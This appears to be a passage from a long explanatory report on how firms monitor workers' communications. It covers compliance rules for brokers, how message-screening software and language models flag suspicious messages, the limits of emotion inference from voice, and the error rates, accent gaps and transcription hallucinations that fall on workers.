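Northgate can choose whether to monitor its chats, but US broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves, must monitor theirs. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, requires them to keep their business communications. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that polices brokers under the SEC's oversight, requires them to review those communications.

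A firm must keep every message sent or received that relates to its "business as such", generally for at least three years. FINRA's *Digital Communication* applies this duty to any messaging app that a firm lets its staff use, and the firm must also supervise the people who send business messages there. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires a registered principal, a manager who has qualified to supervise, to review correspondence and internal messages on certain subjects and leave written evidence of the review. FINRA requires the firm's supervisory system to be "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance, which is a looser standard than catching every breach.

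Firms don't have to read every message. FINRA's predecessor required them to review all correspondence about securities transactions, but dropped this rule in 1998 as email spread. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007) lets firms decide how much to review according to risk, and whether to use software, people or both. They must still have procedures for reviewing messages on certain subjects, including customer complaints. One commenter asked FINRA to exclude text messages because firms' systems generally couldn't capture them. FINRA refused, saying the duty depends on a message's content and audience rather than its technology.

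FINRA accepted in 2014 that firms may screen email with word lists. But Bond Case Briefs' *SEC OKs FINRA's New Supervisory Rules* (2014) quotes FINRA's warning that each supervisor "is responsible for any deficiency in the system's criteria". A firm therefore can't blame the company that sold it the list. Storing messages without checking them isn't enough either. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, fined Toronto-Dominion Bank $4 million for failing to monitor certain communications of hundreds of staff over five years (CFTC annual enforcement results, 2024).

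Under a US rule described in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), a human principal must currently approve each retail communication before use, with exceptions that include posts on interactive online forums. A retail communication is roughly one that reaches more than 25 ordinary investors within 30 days, so a broker's chat with a single client doesn't need approval. In July 2026 FINRA proposed replacing this approval with risk-based supervision, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called one of FINRA's most significant modernisation efforts in this area for over a decade. If FINRA adopts the change, firms will have more room to let software decide which mass messages a person checks.

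European law focuses more on recording conversations and monitoring trades. The Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) requires investment firms to record calls and keep electronic messages that concern client orders or the firm's own trading, even if no trade follows. Firms must keep the records for five years, or seven if the regulator asks, and take reasonable steps to stop staff from doing this business on private devices that the firm can't record. A regulation under the directive also requires firms to carry out periodic, risk-based checks of the records.

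The EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires firms to detect and report orders and transactions that suggest suspected market manipulation or insider dealing, which is trading on confidential information that would move the price. The regulation doesn't expressly require firms to screen every message, but a message can explain a trade that looks odd. Its technical standards require an "appropriate level of human analysis", so firms can't rely on software alone.

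Neither US nor European rules require firms to use AI to screen messages. The firm chooses the software, hires the reviewers, and decides which messages to screen and how suspicious a message must be before a person reads it. These choices strongly affect how closely the firm watches its traders and how often it wrongly suspects them.

### One message under three kinds of screening

Suppose Daniel, a trader at a bank, writes to Erin, a client who manages a fund: "Wait till Thursday on Halden, you'll thank me. Ring my mobile." Halden is a fictional food company that publishes its results on Thursday. Daniel may have confidential information that the results are bad. Or he may think it foolish to buy shares two days before an announcement that could move the price either way, and want Erin to ring his mobile because he is going to lunch.

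The oldest way to screen the message is with a word list, which works like the keyword rules used on calls. The bank's compliance staff fill it with phrases that have turned up in past misconduct, such as "delete this" or "my mobile". A search for "my mobile" alone would also flag "I left my mobile in the taxi". The bank can reduce such mistakes by requiring "ring" or "call" within five words of "mobile". The software still flags Daniel's message, but only because he asks for a phone call, as the list contains nothing about Halden or Thursday.

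To train a classifier, people label thousands of past messages as suspicious or harmless, and a program works out which patterns separate the two groups. In a simple version, each pattern has a weight. For example, "ring my mobile" might add 1.2, "you'll thank me" 0.9 and "wait till" 0.4, with every message starting at minus 1.9 because most are harmless. A message containing all three phrases has a total, z, of 0.6. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns this into a score between 0 and 1, here about 0.65. A bank that flags everything above 0.6 will review the message, while a bank with a limit of 0.7 won't. Modern classifiers use far more complicated patterns, but the bank still has to choose a limit. Classifiers also depend on their examples, and a bank has few confirmed insider tips to train them on.

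The bank can give a language model its written policy, the earlier messages in the thread and a calendar of company results. The model might flag Daniel's message as a possible tip because he is advising a client to wait until the day of Halden's results and is moving the conversation to the phone. If Erin had just asked, "Is it worth buying before the results, or will it jump around?", the model might reasonably treat his reply as ordinary caution. But it can't determine from the thread whether Daniel knew the results.

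The table shows how the three methods would probably treat Daniel's message and some others. These are illustrations, not test results.

| Message | Word list | Trained classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait till Thursday on Halden, you'll thank me. Ring my mobile." | Flags it | Flags it at a limit of 0.6, but not 0.7 | Depends on Erin's earlier question |
| "Ring my mobile when the plumber gets there." | Flags it | Probably ignores it | Ignores it |
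| "Let's carry on in the other app." | Misses it | Flags it if the training examples included similar messages | Flags it |
| "Thursday. Same as last time?" | Misses it | Misses it | Depends on whether it gets the older messages |

Firms can combine the methods, for instance by running a cheap word list on every message and a language model on the matches. That would remove the plumber message from the queue, but it would still miss "Let's carry on in the other app", because the word list wouldn't pass that message to the model. To get the language model's wider coverage, a bank has to run it on every message, or at least on a random sample of the messages the list didn't flag.

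### From the queue to a decision

Erin receives Daniel's message straight away. A typical compliance system sends its output to a reviewer rather than to Daniel, so the screening affects what happens to him afterwards, not the conversation. If the software flags the message, the message enters a queue with the names, the time and the reason for the flag, perhaps with the suspicious words highlighted.

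A junior compliance analyst usually reviews the alert first. She finds Erin's question in the thread and checks whether Daniel's mobile is a work phone, since some banks record calls on those. She also checks whether Halden is on the restricted list, which names companies in which the bank limits trading, often because it holds confidential information about them. If the bank records the phone and Halden isn't on the list, she will probably close the alert with a short note, and Daniel may never learn of the review.

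If the phone is private or Halden is on the list, she escalates the alert to a senior compliance officer. The officer can find out who at the bank was working with Halden, whether Daniel had been in touch with them, and how Erin's fund traded that week. The trading records may not help much, because if Daniel's tip stopped Erin from buying, there would be no trade for other monitoring systems to detect. The message might be the only trace, which is a fair argument for screening messages as well as trades.

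The officer can close the case, send Daniel for training, start disciplinary action or report a suspicion to the regulator. When a European firm suspects that an order or trade involved market abuse, it must report the suspicion without delay and must not tell the suspect. US law likewise bars firms from telling people that they are the subject of a suspicious activity report. The secrecy protects investigations, but it also means Daniel can't explain that he ends half his messages with "you'll thank me".

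Reviewers need some independence from the people they check. In April 2026 a small broker-dealer agreed to pay $125,000 to settle claims, including that it let certain principals review their own messages (Ruscoe, 2026, *FINRA Fines Firm For Letting Execs Supervise Themselves*). The failings had lasted about seven years.

Reviewers also need time. Proofpoint, which sells screening software, warns that a very high rate of flags can create a backlog and cause reviewers to miss problems that need action. It advises firms to refine the word list and to sample random messages as well as flagged ones, since only random messages can reveal what the list misses. Behavox, another vendor, argues in *Your System is Not Enough* that word lists and random samples generally produce very few findings for the number of emails reviewed, and recommends concentrating on particular employees or periods. Both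 companies gain if firms replace their current systems. Still, the problem they describe is what one would expect when misconduct is rare and the listed phrases are broad, as the arithmetic in the section on errors shows.

Unflagged messages get much less attention. Rule 3110 requires a qualified person to be responsible for reviews, but under a risk-based system most messages never reach a person. When software clears Daniel's message at a limit of 0.7, usually no one reviews it. A language model that cuts the queue in half saves reviewers a lot of tedious work, but the bank can learn whether it removed the right messages only by having people check some of them.

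### The spread to ordinary workplace chat

Employers without these duties can also use the tools that banks use to meet them. Microsoft offers Purview Communication Compliance to organisations that use its email and Teams chat service. Microsoft says the tool can detect breaches of SEC or FINRA rules, sensitive or confidential information, harassing or threatening language, and adult content. It selects messages that match an employer's policy and shows them to reviewers, normally after they are sent. A reviewer can have a message removed from Teams, but colleagues may already have read it.

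Microsoft has kept adding to what the product looks for. *RM169212*, a notice of planned features, describes classifiers built with large language models that score messages for the severity of hate or violence. Another notice describes a plan to add sentiment labels to messages that already matched a policy, so that reviewers could start with the riskier ones. The labels change only the order of the queue, but they could move up a message that is angry and otherwise harmless. Microsoft's *MC947833* (2024) extended the product to risky exchanges with generative AI, so an employer can now screen what staff type to a chatbot as well as to each other.

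In 2022 Microsoft announced a classifier for "leavers", which would detect messages that "explicitly express intent to leave the organization" (quoted in Hasnain, 2022). Microsoft's reason was that people about to leave might take data with them. Hasnain, in a blog post named *MC387035* after Microsoft's notice, accepted the classifiers for fraud and money laundering but objected to this one. By late July, Microsoft had updated its notice, *MC387035* (2022), to thank customers for their feedback and say it would not roll out the leavers classifier as outlined. Planning to change jobs is legal and common, and a reviewer who learns of an employee's plans can't easily disregard them when pay is next reviewed.

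Microsoft says in its privacy guide that pseudonyms replace names by default for specific roles, including the analysts who review Communication Compliance alerts. In the guide's example, a reviewer sees John Smith as ANON2340. The employer may eventually need to identify the sender in order to discipline them. heise online's *Microsoft Purview* reports that Microsoft is giving analysts the ability to reveal users' names when they monitor AI prompts. Even if the name stays hidden, a message such as "can you cover my Leeds shift, the twins are ill again" may identify its author to anyone who knows the team.

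Aware, which the security company Mimecast bought in 2024, became known for analysing messages in services such as Slack and Teams. CNBC reported in February 2024 that its customers included Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks, and that its data covered about 20 billion interactions among more than three million employees. Its analytics can show how groups of staff react to a new policy, and its models screen messages for bullying, harassment and discrimination. Jeff Schumann, then Aware's chief executive, told CNBC that the analytics product can't flag individual names, but that a separate investigation tool can in cases of extreme threats or other risks the client has defined.

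Both of Aware's products send results to the employer after people have written their messages. Delta told CNBC that it used Aware to follow trends and sentiment and to keep legal records, while AstraZeneca said it used the investigation tool but didn't monitor sentiment or toxicity. A customer list therefore shows little about how closely any one company watches its staff. Employers in ordinary workplaces also decide for themselves what counts as a risk, and some have considered blocking union-related words, which a later section covers.

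### Fines for business talk on private apps

Screening works only on messages the employer can capture, and much of the finance industry had moved some business conversations elsewhere. In December 2021, US regulators began bringing cases against firms that had not kept messages about business that staff sent by text or on apps such as WhatsApp. The SEC (2026) counts 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since its 2022 fiscal year. The CFTC had imposed over $1.23 billion on 28 institutions by December 2024. Together these penalties come to about $3.5 billion, and Compliance Week gives a total of nearly $3.6 billion. Toronto-Dominion paid the CFTC $4 million for failing to monitor messages and another $75 million in the same year for failings involving unapproved channels.

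The SEC has since disowned the campaign. In its April 2026 release on the previous fiscal year's results, it said that these cases identified no direct harm to investors and called them a misallocation of resources. Choe and Patrone (2026), in *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*, report that the SEC had brought no similar actions since January 2025. However, Hoyle (2026), in *FINRA Is Still Following Off-Channel Enforcement Even If the SEC Isn’t Leading*, reports that Velox Clearing paid the SEC $500,000 in June 2025, on top of $1.3 million to FINRA, after its chief executive and senior staff used WeChat for client business. The SEC has also refused to undo earlier settlements.

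FINRA has continued to fine firms, though for much smaller amounts:

- Benjamin F. Edwards & Co. paid $750,000 for failing for years to supervise, keep and produce thousands of messages, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA fines Benjamin Edwards $750k over text message failures* (2026).
- A San Francisco broker-dealer paid $600,000 in March 2026. FINRA's chief executive had said that week that such a case would indicate a "real breakdown" in oversight, Jarvis (2026), in *FINRA Fines Broker-Dealer $600K For Off-Channel Violations*, reported.
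- In its April 2026 list of disciplinary actions, FINRA (2026) included a firm that neither reviewed nor kept hundreds of business messages on unapproved platforms.

The underlying duty hasn't changed. According to Gibson Dunn, SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, has asked the SEC to limit record-keeping mainly to formal, written messages to clients and to let each firm decide how best to supervise its staff. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC had two record-keeping proposals on its agenda for October, including one to clarify or remove the phrase "business as such". Neither appears to have come out by early December.

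The strongest case for supervision comes from a lawsuit that the SEC continued to pursue. It alleges that representatives of Arete Wealth Management used text messages to conceal how they solicited investors for an oil and gas offering that turned out to be a fraud. In February 2026, a federal judge allowed the record-keeping charges to proceed. Choe and Patrone explain that the representatives knew the firm banned texting, and the judge inferred that they also knew the firm wouldn't keep the messages. The allegations remain unproven, but they describe people who left the firm's approved channels to avoid monitoring.

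Most of the penalties don't establish that motive. Clients use WhatsApp, and a banker may just be replying where the client wrote. The SEC's point about harm also has limits, because nobody can tell what was in the missing messages. The cases do establish that official channels held only part of the conversation at dozens of large firms, and that some senior staff were breaking the rules themselves. The bank's software can flag Daniel's "Ring my mobile", but it can't analyse Erin's call if the phone is private.

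Firms have responded by banning private apps, paying for versions of those apps that archive messages, and having staff certify that they follow the rules. FINRA's 2007 notice also suggested that firms consider getting employees' permission to access personal devices they use for business. That could recover some of the missing messages, but it would also extend monitoring to phones that employees use to write to their families.

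## Inferring emotion from a worker's voice and words

Compliance software that flags a trader's message points to words the trader wrote. Some call-centre vendors go further and claim their software can tell what a worker feels. This is emotion inference, a system's guess at what a person feels based on their voice, face, body or words. Vendors often use "emotion", "tone", "mood" and "sentiment" interchangeably, but a product can measure one well and another badly or not at all.

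### Four things a product might measure

Suppose Priya, back on Northgate Energy's phones, tells a customer, "I'm sorry, we can't refund that fee, and the account is now closed." She says it gently, near the end of a nine-hour shift, while wishing the customer would hang up.

| What a product might measure | In Priya's case | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic facts | Quiet, steady pitch, 150 words a minute | Measure the recording again |
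| Displayed manner | Kind and patient | Ask several listeners how she sounds |
| Felt emotion | Tired and impatient | Ask Priya, if she is willing to say |
| Sentiment of the words | Negative ("can't", "closed") | Read the transcript |

All four descriptions are correct. If Northgate scored her on sentiment, she would lose marks for delivering bad news, however well she did it. If an emotion model labelled her "calm", it would be right about her manner and wrong about her feelings. The difference also matters legally, because the EU has banned emotion recognition at work since February 2025, as Fisher (2026) notes in *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?*

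Christl compared what several vendors' products analyse with what the vendors promised, mostly in marketing material from early 2023.

| Product | What it analyses | What the vendor claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Cogito | Pace, pauses, interruptions, slow replies, "energy" | Over 200 indicators of "emotional state", and an "objective measure" of how the customer perceives the call |
| CallMiner | Items such as politeness, compliments and clear speech | "Objective" scores for effort, emotion and customer satisfaction |
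| Observe.AI | Tone of voice, speech rate, volume, "empathy statements" | The mood and emotion in each part of a call |
| Voci | Acoustic features and the sentiment of words | Positive, negative, improving or worsening emotion |

CallMiner, like Cogito, can prompt workers during calls. Observe.AI gives supervisors dashboards that pick out "top and bottom performers". These products mostly analyse sound or words, but the claims made for them are about feelings or the customer's opinion, so Cogito could time every silence correctly and still be wrong about a speaker's emotional state.

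### How developers train a speech emotion model

Developers start with recordings labelled with emotions such as "angry" or "sad". In some collections, the label is the emotion an actor was asked to portray. For EMO-DB, a widely used German collection, ten actors spoke everyday sentences as if they were angry, bored, happy and so on. In other collections, annotators listen to each clip and choose the emotion they think they hear. Neither kind of label shows what the speaker felt.

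A program then turns each clip into numbers, called features. Older systems calculated features such as average pitch, the range of loudness and the balance of high and low frequencies. Newer ones often use a large speech model, already trained on unlabelled audio, to produce the features. A classifier learns which features go with which labels, like the classifiers that screen traders' messages, but it chooses among several emotions.

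The classifier gives each emotion a raw score, z. To get a probability, it divides e^z for that emotion by the sum of e^z for all the emotions. If Priya's sentence scores 2.0 for angry, 1.5 for neutral, 0.3 for sad and −0.5 for happy, the probabilities are about 53, 32, 10 and 4 percent, and the software reports anger. The probabilities have to add up to 100 percent across the available labels, so if "tired" isn't one of them, the software gives a tired voice one of the other labels.

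Finally, developers test the model on clips held out of training. These usually come from the same collection, recorded with the same microphones and labelled in the same way. If they also come from the same actors, the model may have learned only how those actors play anger. Researchers often drop clips that annotators disagreed on, so the test excludes the most ambiguous voices.

An accuracy of 80 percent means that the model chose the same label as the annotators for 80 percent of the clips. If the annotators' labels match the speakers' own accounts of their feelings 60 percent of the time, and the model's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' mistakes, the model will match the speakers' accounts on only about half the clips.

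### A tired worker on a bad line

An actor playing anger wants listeners to notice it, but Priya's job requires her to hide hers. Tiredness also tends to make a voice slower and flatter, which is how many actors play sadness or boredom. A classifier may therefore match her voice closely to the wrong label.

Phone lines cut out the low frequencies that carry the basic pitch of most adult voices, so software has to work out the pitch from higher frequencies. An employer can avoid this by recording from the headset before the sound reaches the phone network, but a weak home connection may still leave gaps in the audio. Loudness is even less reliable than pitch. If a worker's microphone slips from three centimetres from her mouth to six, the level falls by about 6 decibels even though her voice hasn't changed. Many headsets also adjust the volume automatically, which removes some of the difference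 between a raised voice and a soft one.

A laboratory score is weak evidence about Priya until someone tests the model on recordings like hers, which developers don't always do. *AI-Enabled Real-Time Emotion Recognition in Addiction Helplines Using SenseVoice-S* (Gökkaya, Mioch and Todorova, 2026) describes a prototype meant to help helpline operators notice distress during calls from relatives of people with addictions. The researchers tested it in a small user study and on CREMA-D, a collection of recordings of actors speaking set sentences. The results suggest that the prototype is technically feasible, but an actor's fear may sound little like the fear of a parent trying to stay composed.

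### What researchers have been testing

In *Unrequited Emotions*, Wong, Talat and colleagues (2026) examined how well the data used in speech emotion research fit the reasons for doing it. They found 959 papers in well-known speech, language and machine-learning venues, drew a random sample of 108 spread across years and venues, and dropped 20 that were mainly about something else. For the remaining 88, they noted the researchers' stated reasons for the work, the recordings used and the emotions studied.

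The papers' most common aim was to make voice assistants and other machines respond better to people. Sixteen papers mentioned healthcare, and 15 mentioned screening calls, such as those to emergency or customer service lines. The choice of recordings had little to do with these aims. About 64 percent of the papers used at least one of six popular collections of recordings, four of which consist of acted speech. The most popular, IEMOCAP, contains scripted and improvised scenes by actors. It appeared in 41 percent of the papers, including at least one for every stated aim.

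The recordings used in research on screening calls have become less suited to call centres. Nine of the 15 papers on the subject date from 2015 or earlier, and seven of those used recordings that the researchers had collected themselves. The six published since 2019 all used ready-made collections, most of them acted. The emotions studied are also a poor match for call centres. About three-quarters of the 88 papers studied anger and 27 percent studied disgust, but only 8 percent studied stress and 3 percent frustration. A call-centre manager would probably care more about stress and frustration than about disgust.

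Wong and colleagues accept that shared speech collections let researchers compare results and that research needn't match its eventual use exactly. They worry that people may take a good result as evidence that a model detects what speakers feel, when it often shows only how well the model reproduces listeners' impressions. They also cite a 2023 study in which models did poorly on new collections, even when the old and new collections both contained acted laboratory speech.

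The survey covers a modest sample of published research, so it can't show what vendors do with their private data. But *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), which deals with written conversations, also identifies a mismatch between the data for emotion recognition and real service dialogue.

### The argument for the tools

The argument for using emotion inference in a call centre holds only if emotion shows in the voice, it shows in much the same way in different people, the model captures it, and knowing about it improves service.

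Listeners can pick up some of the emotion in a person's voice. In the CREMA-D study, people who heard only the audio named the emotion an actor intended about 41 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent for guessing among the six labels. The signal is weak even though the actors were trying to make the emotion obvious. Faces are unreliable too. Tech Brew reports an expert's remark to The Atlantic that Americans scowl only about a third of the time when they are angry, and people also scowl when they concentrate. A defender of the tools can reply that an employer only needs to know how a worker sounds, since that is all the customer hears. This is a good reply, but it gives up the claim that the tools can detect what the worker feels.

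The idea that everyone shows emotion in the same way owes much to the psychologist Paul Ekman, who theorised that people across cultures express six basic emotions. In *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (2023), Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues note that most emotion-inference models use categories of this kind and that other psychologists dispute the theory. They also cite a study in which software assigned more negative emotions to Black faces, regardless of how much the people smiled. Because that study examined faces, it shows a risk of similar bias in voice software but doesn't prove it.

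Developers can reduce differences between voices by comparing each worker with her own average. Suppose Priya's pitch averages 190 hertz with a standard deviation of 20. A pitch of 230 is two standard deviations above her average, but only half a standard deviation above average for a colleague who averages 220 with the same spread. This corrects for a naturally high voice, but it doesn't help if Priya goes quiet when she is angry and her colleague gets loud. It also requires the employer to keep a profile of each worker's voice.

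Vendors can answer the complaint about actors by training on real calls. Observe.AI says it used 10 million hours of recordings. That should help with accents, noise and poor connections, but the recordings don't come with emotion labels. If annotators supply the labels, the model still reproduces outsiders' impressions of the speaker's emotions.

Asking workers how they feel would be better than inferring it from their voices. In a month-long study, Uichin Lee and colleagues asked professional call agents to report their stress after each call. According to NYU's *Your Call Center Rep Is Emotionally Exhausted*, the 18 agents worked for a South Korean city government, and some of the strongest predictors of their stress were the length of the call, the type of inquiry and the notes they typed. An employer could therefore learn a lot about which calls wear people out from ordinary task records,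 without analyzing anyone's voice.

The evidence that knowing about emotion improves service is mostly about customers' emotions. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of Alibaba's customer service, cites earlier findings that customers' negative emotions add to the work and can reinforce themselves as a chat goes on. An early warning could let someone step in before a chat gets worse. On the phone, though, workers often notice a customer's emotion without help. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, interviewed 13 workers at a Chinese power company whose software labelled the customer's emotion during the call. Most ignored the labels and said they could easily recognise the emotion themselves, and one said the software judged tone only by volume.

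Inferring a worker's own emotion helps the customer only if the worker then does something differently. *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025) notes that customers are more likely to trust an employee who meets their emotional needs, particularly if the emotion seems genuine. A worker who says a sympathetic phrase because software prompted her may not sound sincere. Prompts also take attention. Christl cites a manager's 2018 estimate that workers using CallMiner saw three to five notifications a minute, or 30 to 50 on a ten-minute call.

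Supervisors already coach workers on how they sound, and some workers might prefer a private cue from software to a talk with the boss. But Cogito, for example, also sends its cues to the supervisor.

### Performing for the customer and the machine

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term "emotional labour" for managing one's feelings and how one shows them because a job requires it. Workers did this long before emotion software was sold. For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 workers in the UK and Greece, mostly in call centres. One worker in Greece recalled feedback that she hadn't been "very empathic" and should lower her voice. That feedback came from people, and the study names no emotion-inference software.

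When an employer uses emotion inference, a worker has to sound right to a program as well as to the person she is talking to, and she usually can't see the program's rules. For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 US workers in 2021. Six knew that their employer used emotion inference, and the other nine discussed how it might affect them. One customer service representative said that if the software judged that she wasn't "perky enough", she got a whispered message during the call asking her to smile more.

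A teacher in the same study worked under software that analysed her face and voice during remote lessons and contributed to her performance metrics. She lowered her tone and controlled her expression so that her employer wouldn't learn that she was stressed or disagreed with a lesson plan. She had been able to keep her feelings private by acting cheerful, but under the software she came to believe that she couldn't even have negative feelings at work, whatever she showed. Roemmich and colleagues point out that such effects don't depend on accuracy. A worker who thinks the software can detect anger has to guard against that, even if the software is inaccurate.

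To meet the same target for cheerfulness, some people have to do much more of this work than colleagues whose customers are polite. Two Black women in the study, a customer service representative and a healthcare aide, described staying positive with racist customers and patients while software monitored their emotions in real time.

Behaviour that the software scores well can also conflict with doing the job well. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024) draws on Reddit posts and interviews with ten workers, one of whom had taught English online. After one lesson, her software reported that she had smiled in only 17 of the 30 minutes and that her voice lacked inflection. She often used props, and the software counted looking away to fetch one as a lack of eye contact. Repeated flags could cost her pay, so the safest approach would have been to stop using props and smile at the camera.

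In the larger survey by Corvite and colleagues, 395 US adults answered open questions about the benefits and risks of emotion inference at work. About 32 percent saw no benefit to themselves, although others hoped it might, for example, alert an employer to burnout. About 36 percent worried that employers would accept wrong inferences at face value. Only 7.6 percent said they would change their behaviour or feelings to suit the system, for instance by faking a smile, though more might have said so if asked directly. One person expected to spend "a massive amount of energy masking", or imitating the behaviour that others expect, even when alone in the office.

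These answers were hypothetical. The workers with direct experience are few, and they often volunteered for studies of monitoring. Their accounts clearly show what the extra work involves, but not how many people do it.

### Counting "please" and "thank you"

Burger King's headset assistant can count how often cashiers say "please" and "thank you", and a vendor might say that such software measures friendliness. The press sometimes goes further, as when Outsource Accelerator's *AI now tracks worker emotions, not just productivity* includes the headset in a wave of AI that judges how workers feel.

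The count only measures how often cashiers say certain words. It doesn't capture sentiment, since "no, thank you" counts the same as "thank you so much". Friendliness shows in a person's manner, so the vendor's claim depends on whether cashiers who use these words more often also come across as friendlier.

The chain could test this by asking independent listeners to rate several hundred orders without seeing the counts. If the correlation between counts and ratings were 0.5, the counts would account for only a quarter (0.5 squared) of the variation in the ratings. The test should also allow for the length of the order, since a family buying six meals gives the cashier more chances to say "please" than someone buying a coffee.

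Even a count that passed the test might stop working once managers used it, because cashiers can add a "thank you" to every sentence without being any friendlier. Christl cites an insurance call-centre agent's claim, first reported in 2020, that staff could meet their empathy metrics just by saying "sorry" a lot. The chain would therefore have to repeat the test after the cashiers learned what the software was counting.

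If the employer only wants cashiers to say "thank you", counting the phrase is enough, and the report can read "said 'thank you' in 80 percent of orders" rather than "80 percent friendly".

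## Errors in monitoring and who bears their cost

All monitoring software makes mistakes, but an accuracy figure doesn't show how much harm those mistakes do. A wrongly flagged message may take up three minutes of a reviewer's time, while a worker who wrongly fails an identity check could lose her bonus. The error burden is the lost time, lost money, stress or discipline that a system's mistakes cause, and who bears it.

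### Rare violations and false alerts

Suppose a bank screens 100,000 messages a day, 10 of which break the rules. Its software catches 95 percent of violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of innocent messages. On an average day, it flags 9.5 violations and about 2,000 innocent messages. Its precision, the share of alerts that are real violations, is therefore about 0.5 percent, and reviewers have to open more than 200 alerts on average to find one violation.

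Reviewing about 2,000 alerts a day at three minutes each takes about 100 hours, or the full working day of 13 people. When 99.5 percent of those alerts are false alarms, it is hard for reviewers to stay attentive.

Catching all 10 violations would hardly improve the tool's precision, which would still be 0.5 percent. Wrongly flagging 0.2 percent of innocent messages instead of 2 percent would raise precision to 4.5 percent. For half of the alerts to be real, the tool could wrongly flag only about one innocent message in 10,500.

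The bank can also screen a group in which violations are more common, as Behavox recommends. If 1 in 100 messages from one trading desk breaks the rules, about 32 percent of the same software's alerts on that desk's messages are correct. But all the false alerts are then about innocent people on that desk, and the bank learns nothing about anyone else.

When a firm screens everyone, false alerts reach nearly everyone. If 2,000 people send 50 messages each per day, the software flags an average of one innocent message per person per day. Someone in compliance would read more than 200 harmless messages a year from Daniel, the trader in the earlier example, probably without his knowledge. He would lose only some privacy from most of these alerts. But if reviewers wrongly escalate 1 in 200 false alerts, ten innocent messages a day across the firm lead to further investigation, as many as there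 are real violations.

### Accents and dialects

Software that screens written messages works from the exact words, but on calls, mistakes can begin with speech recognition. Researchers usually report the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. Many of these errors don't affect an employee's score, but a single one can. If an employee says "I can't waive the fee" and the software writes "can", the employee appears to have offered to waive it.

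*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people reading aloud. In each set, it compared a standard US or southern British accent with the accent the recognisers handled worst. The average gap in word error rate ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 points for English with a Vietnamese accent. The gap narrowed significantly over the period in only two of the eight sets.

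These are worst cases, and the averages include some weak systems, so a good commercial product may do better. But a newer system can be much worse for a particular group. For speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, a 2023 system from Meta had an error rate 65 points higher than an earlier one from OpenAI on one set of sentences. An employer that switches to a new recogniser could therefore lower some workers' scores, even if transcripts improve on average.

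*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports error rates for several recent speech recognition models by speakers' ethnic group. Whisper large-v3, a widely used OpenAI model, got 9.4 percent of words wrong for White speakers and 10.2 percent for Black speakers. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B got 2.8 percent wrong for White speakers and 8.5 percent for Black speakers. This newer model made fewer errors for both groups, but the gap between them grew from 0.8 to 5.7 percentage points. Black workers could still benefit from a switch to the newer model if their employer marks each worker against a fixed standard, but they could lose if it ranks workers against each other.

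Differences between dialects can be larger still. *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on a system for Caribbean emergency calls, cites an 89 percent word error rate for Whisper Large on Jamaican Patois. A smaller version of Whisper had a 30 percent error rate after researchers trained it on Patois recordings. Much of the problem was therefore a lack of suitable training data, which a vendor can fix by paying for recordings. Vendors also need to test combinations of traits, because separate averages for gender and dialect could hide high error rates for a particular group. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) cites a study of four US dialects in which the systems did worst for women who spoke minority dialects.

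### Words that nobody said

Speech recognisers can also invent text. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested Whisper large-v3 on recordings without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. The model produced text for 62 percent of 42 clips of background noise from a quiet room and for 97 percent of 600 music clips. The rate depends heavily on the recordings. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test in which the same model produced text for 40 percent of clips without speech.

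Whisper invents text because the component that writes the transcript is a language model. When the audio contains little clear speech, it produces phrases that were common in its training data, such as "thank you for watching". Customer calls have many such stretches, including hold music and long waits. When the employer records the two sides separately, the worker's channel is also silent whenever she is listening. An invented "thank you" could raise her score for courtesy.

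In real conversations, obvious failures are much rarer. Zolkepli searched 8,000 clips from recorded conference calls and kept 31, about 0.4 percent. The search looked only for long repetitions and for words written where another program detected no speech, so it would have missed a plausible sentence added to something a person really said.

People with speech impairments may face more of these errors. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study that ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from a research collection on aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38 percent of those were harmful, for example because they referred to violence. The rate was higher for speakers with longer pauses, a symptom of aphasia. The study doesn't show how the software treats a worker who stutters or slurs her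 words.

Training a speech recogniser not to invent words during silence can make it miss real speech. One version of Whisper, adapted for Malay, wrote words for only 17 percent of the quiet-room clips. But it recovered only 41 percent of the test phrases that were actually spoken, compared with 70 percent for the original Whisper large-v3. A worker could avoid being blamed for an insult the software invented, but lose marks because it left out a disclosure she had made. Zolkepli reduced both errors by training the model on clips without speech and on computer-generated speech containing the phrases it tends to invent. The best version wrote words for 2.4 percent of the quiet-room clips and recovered 83 percent of the test phrases.

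### The same call under a different name

Even with a good transcript, irrelevant details can change how a language model scores a call. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested 18 language models for this problem, using 3,000 real transcripts from 12 industries. The researchers worked at Observe.AI, which sells call-scoring software. The calls averaged about 20 minutes, and the transcripts had a word error rate of 11.2 percent. The models answered yes-or-no questions like those on real scorecards, such as whether the worker resolved the customer's issue.

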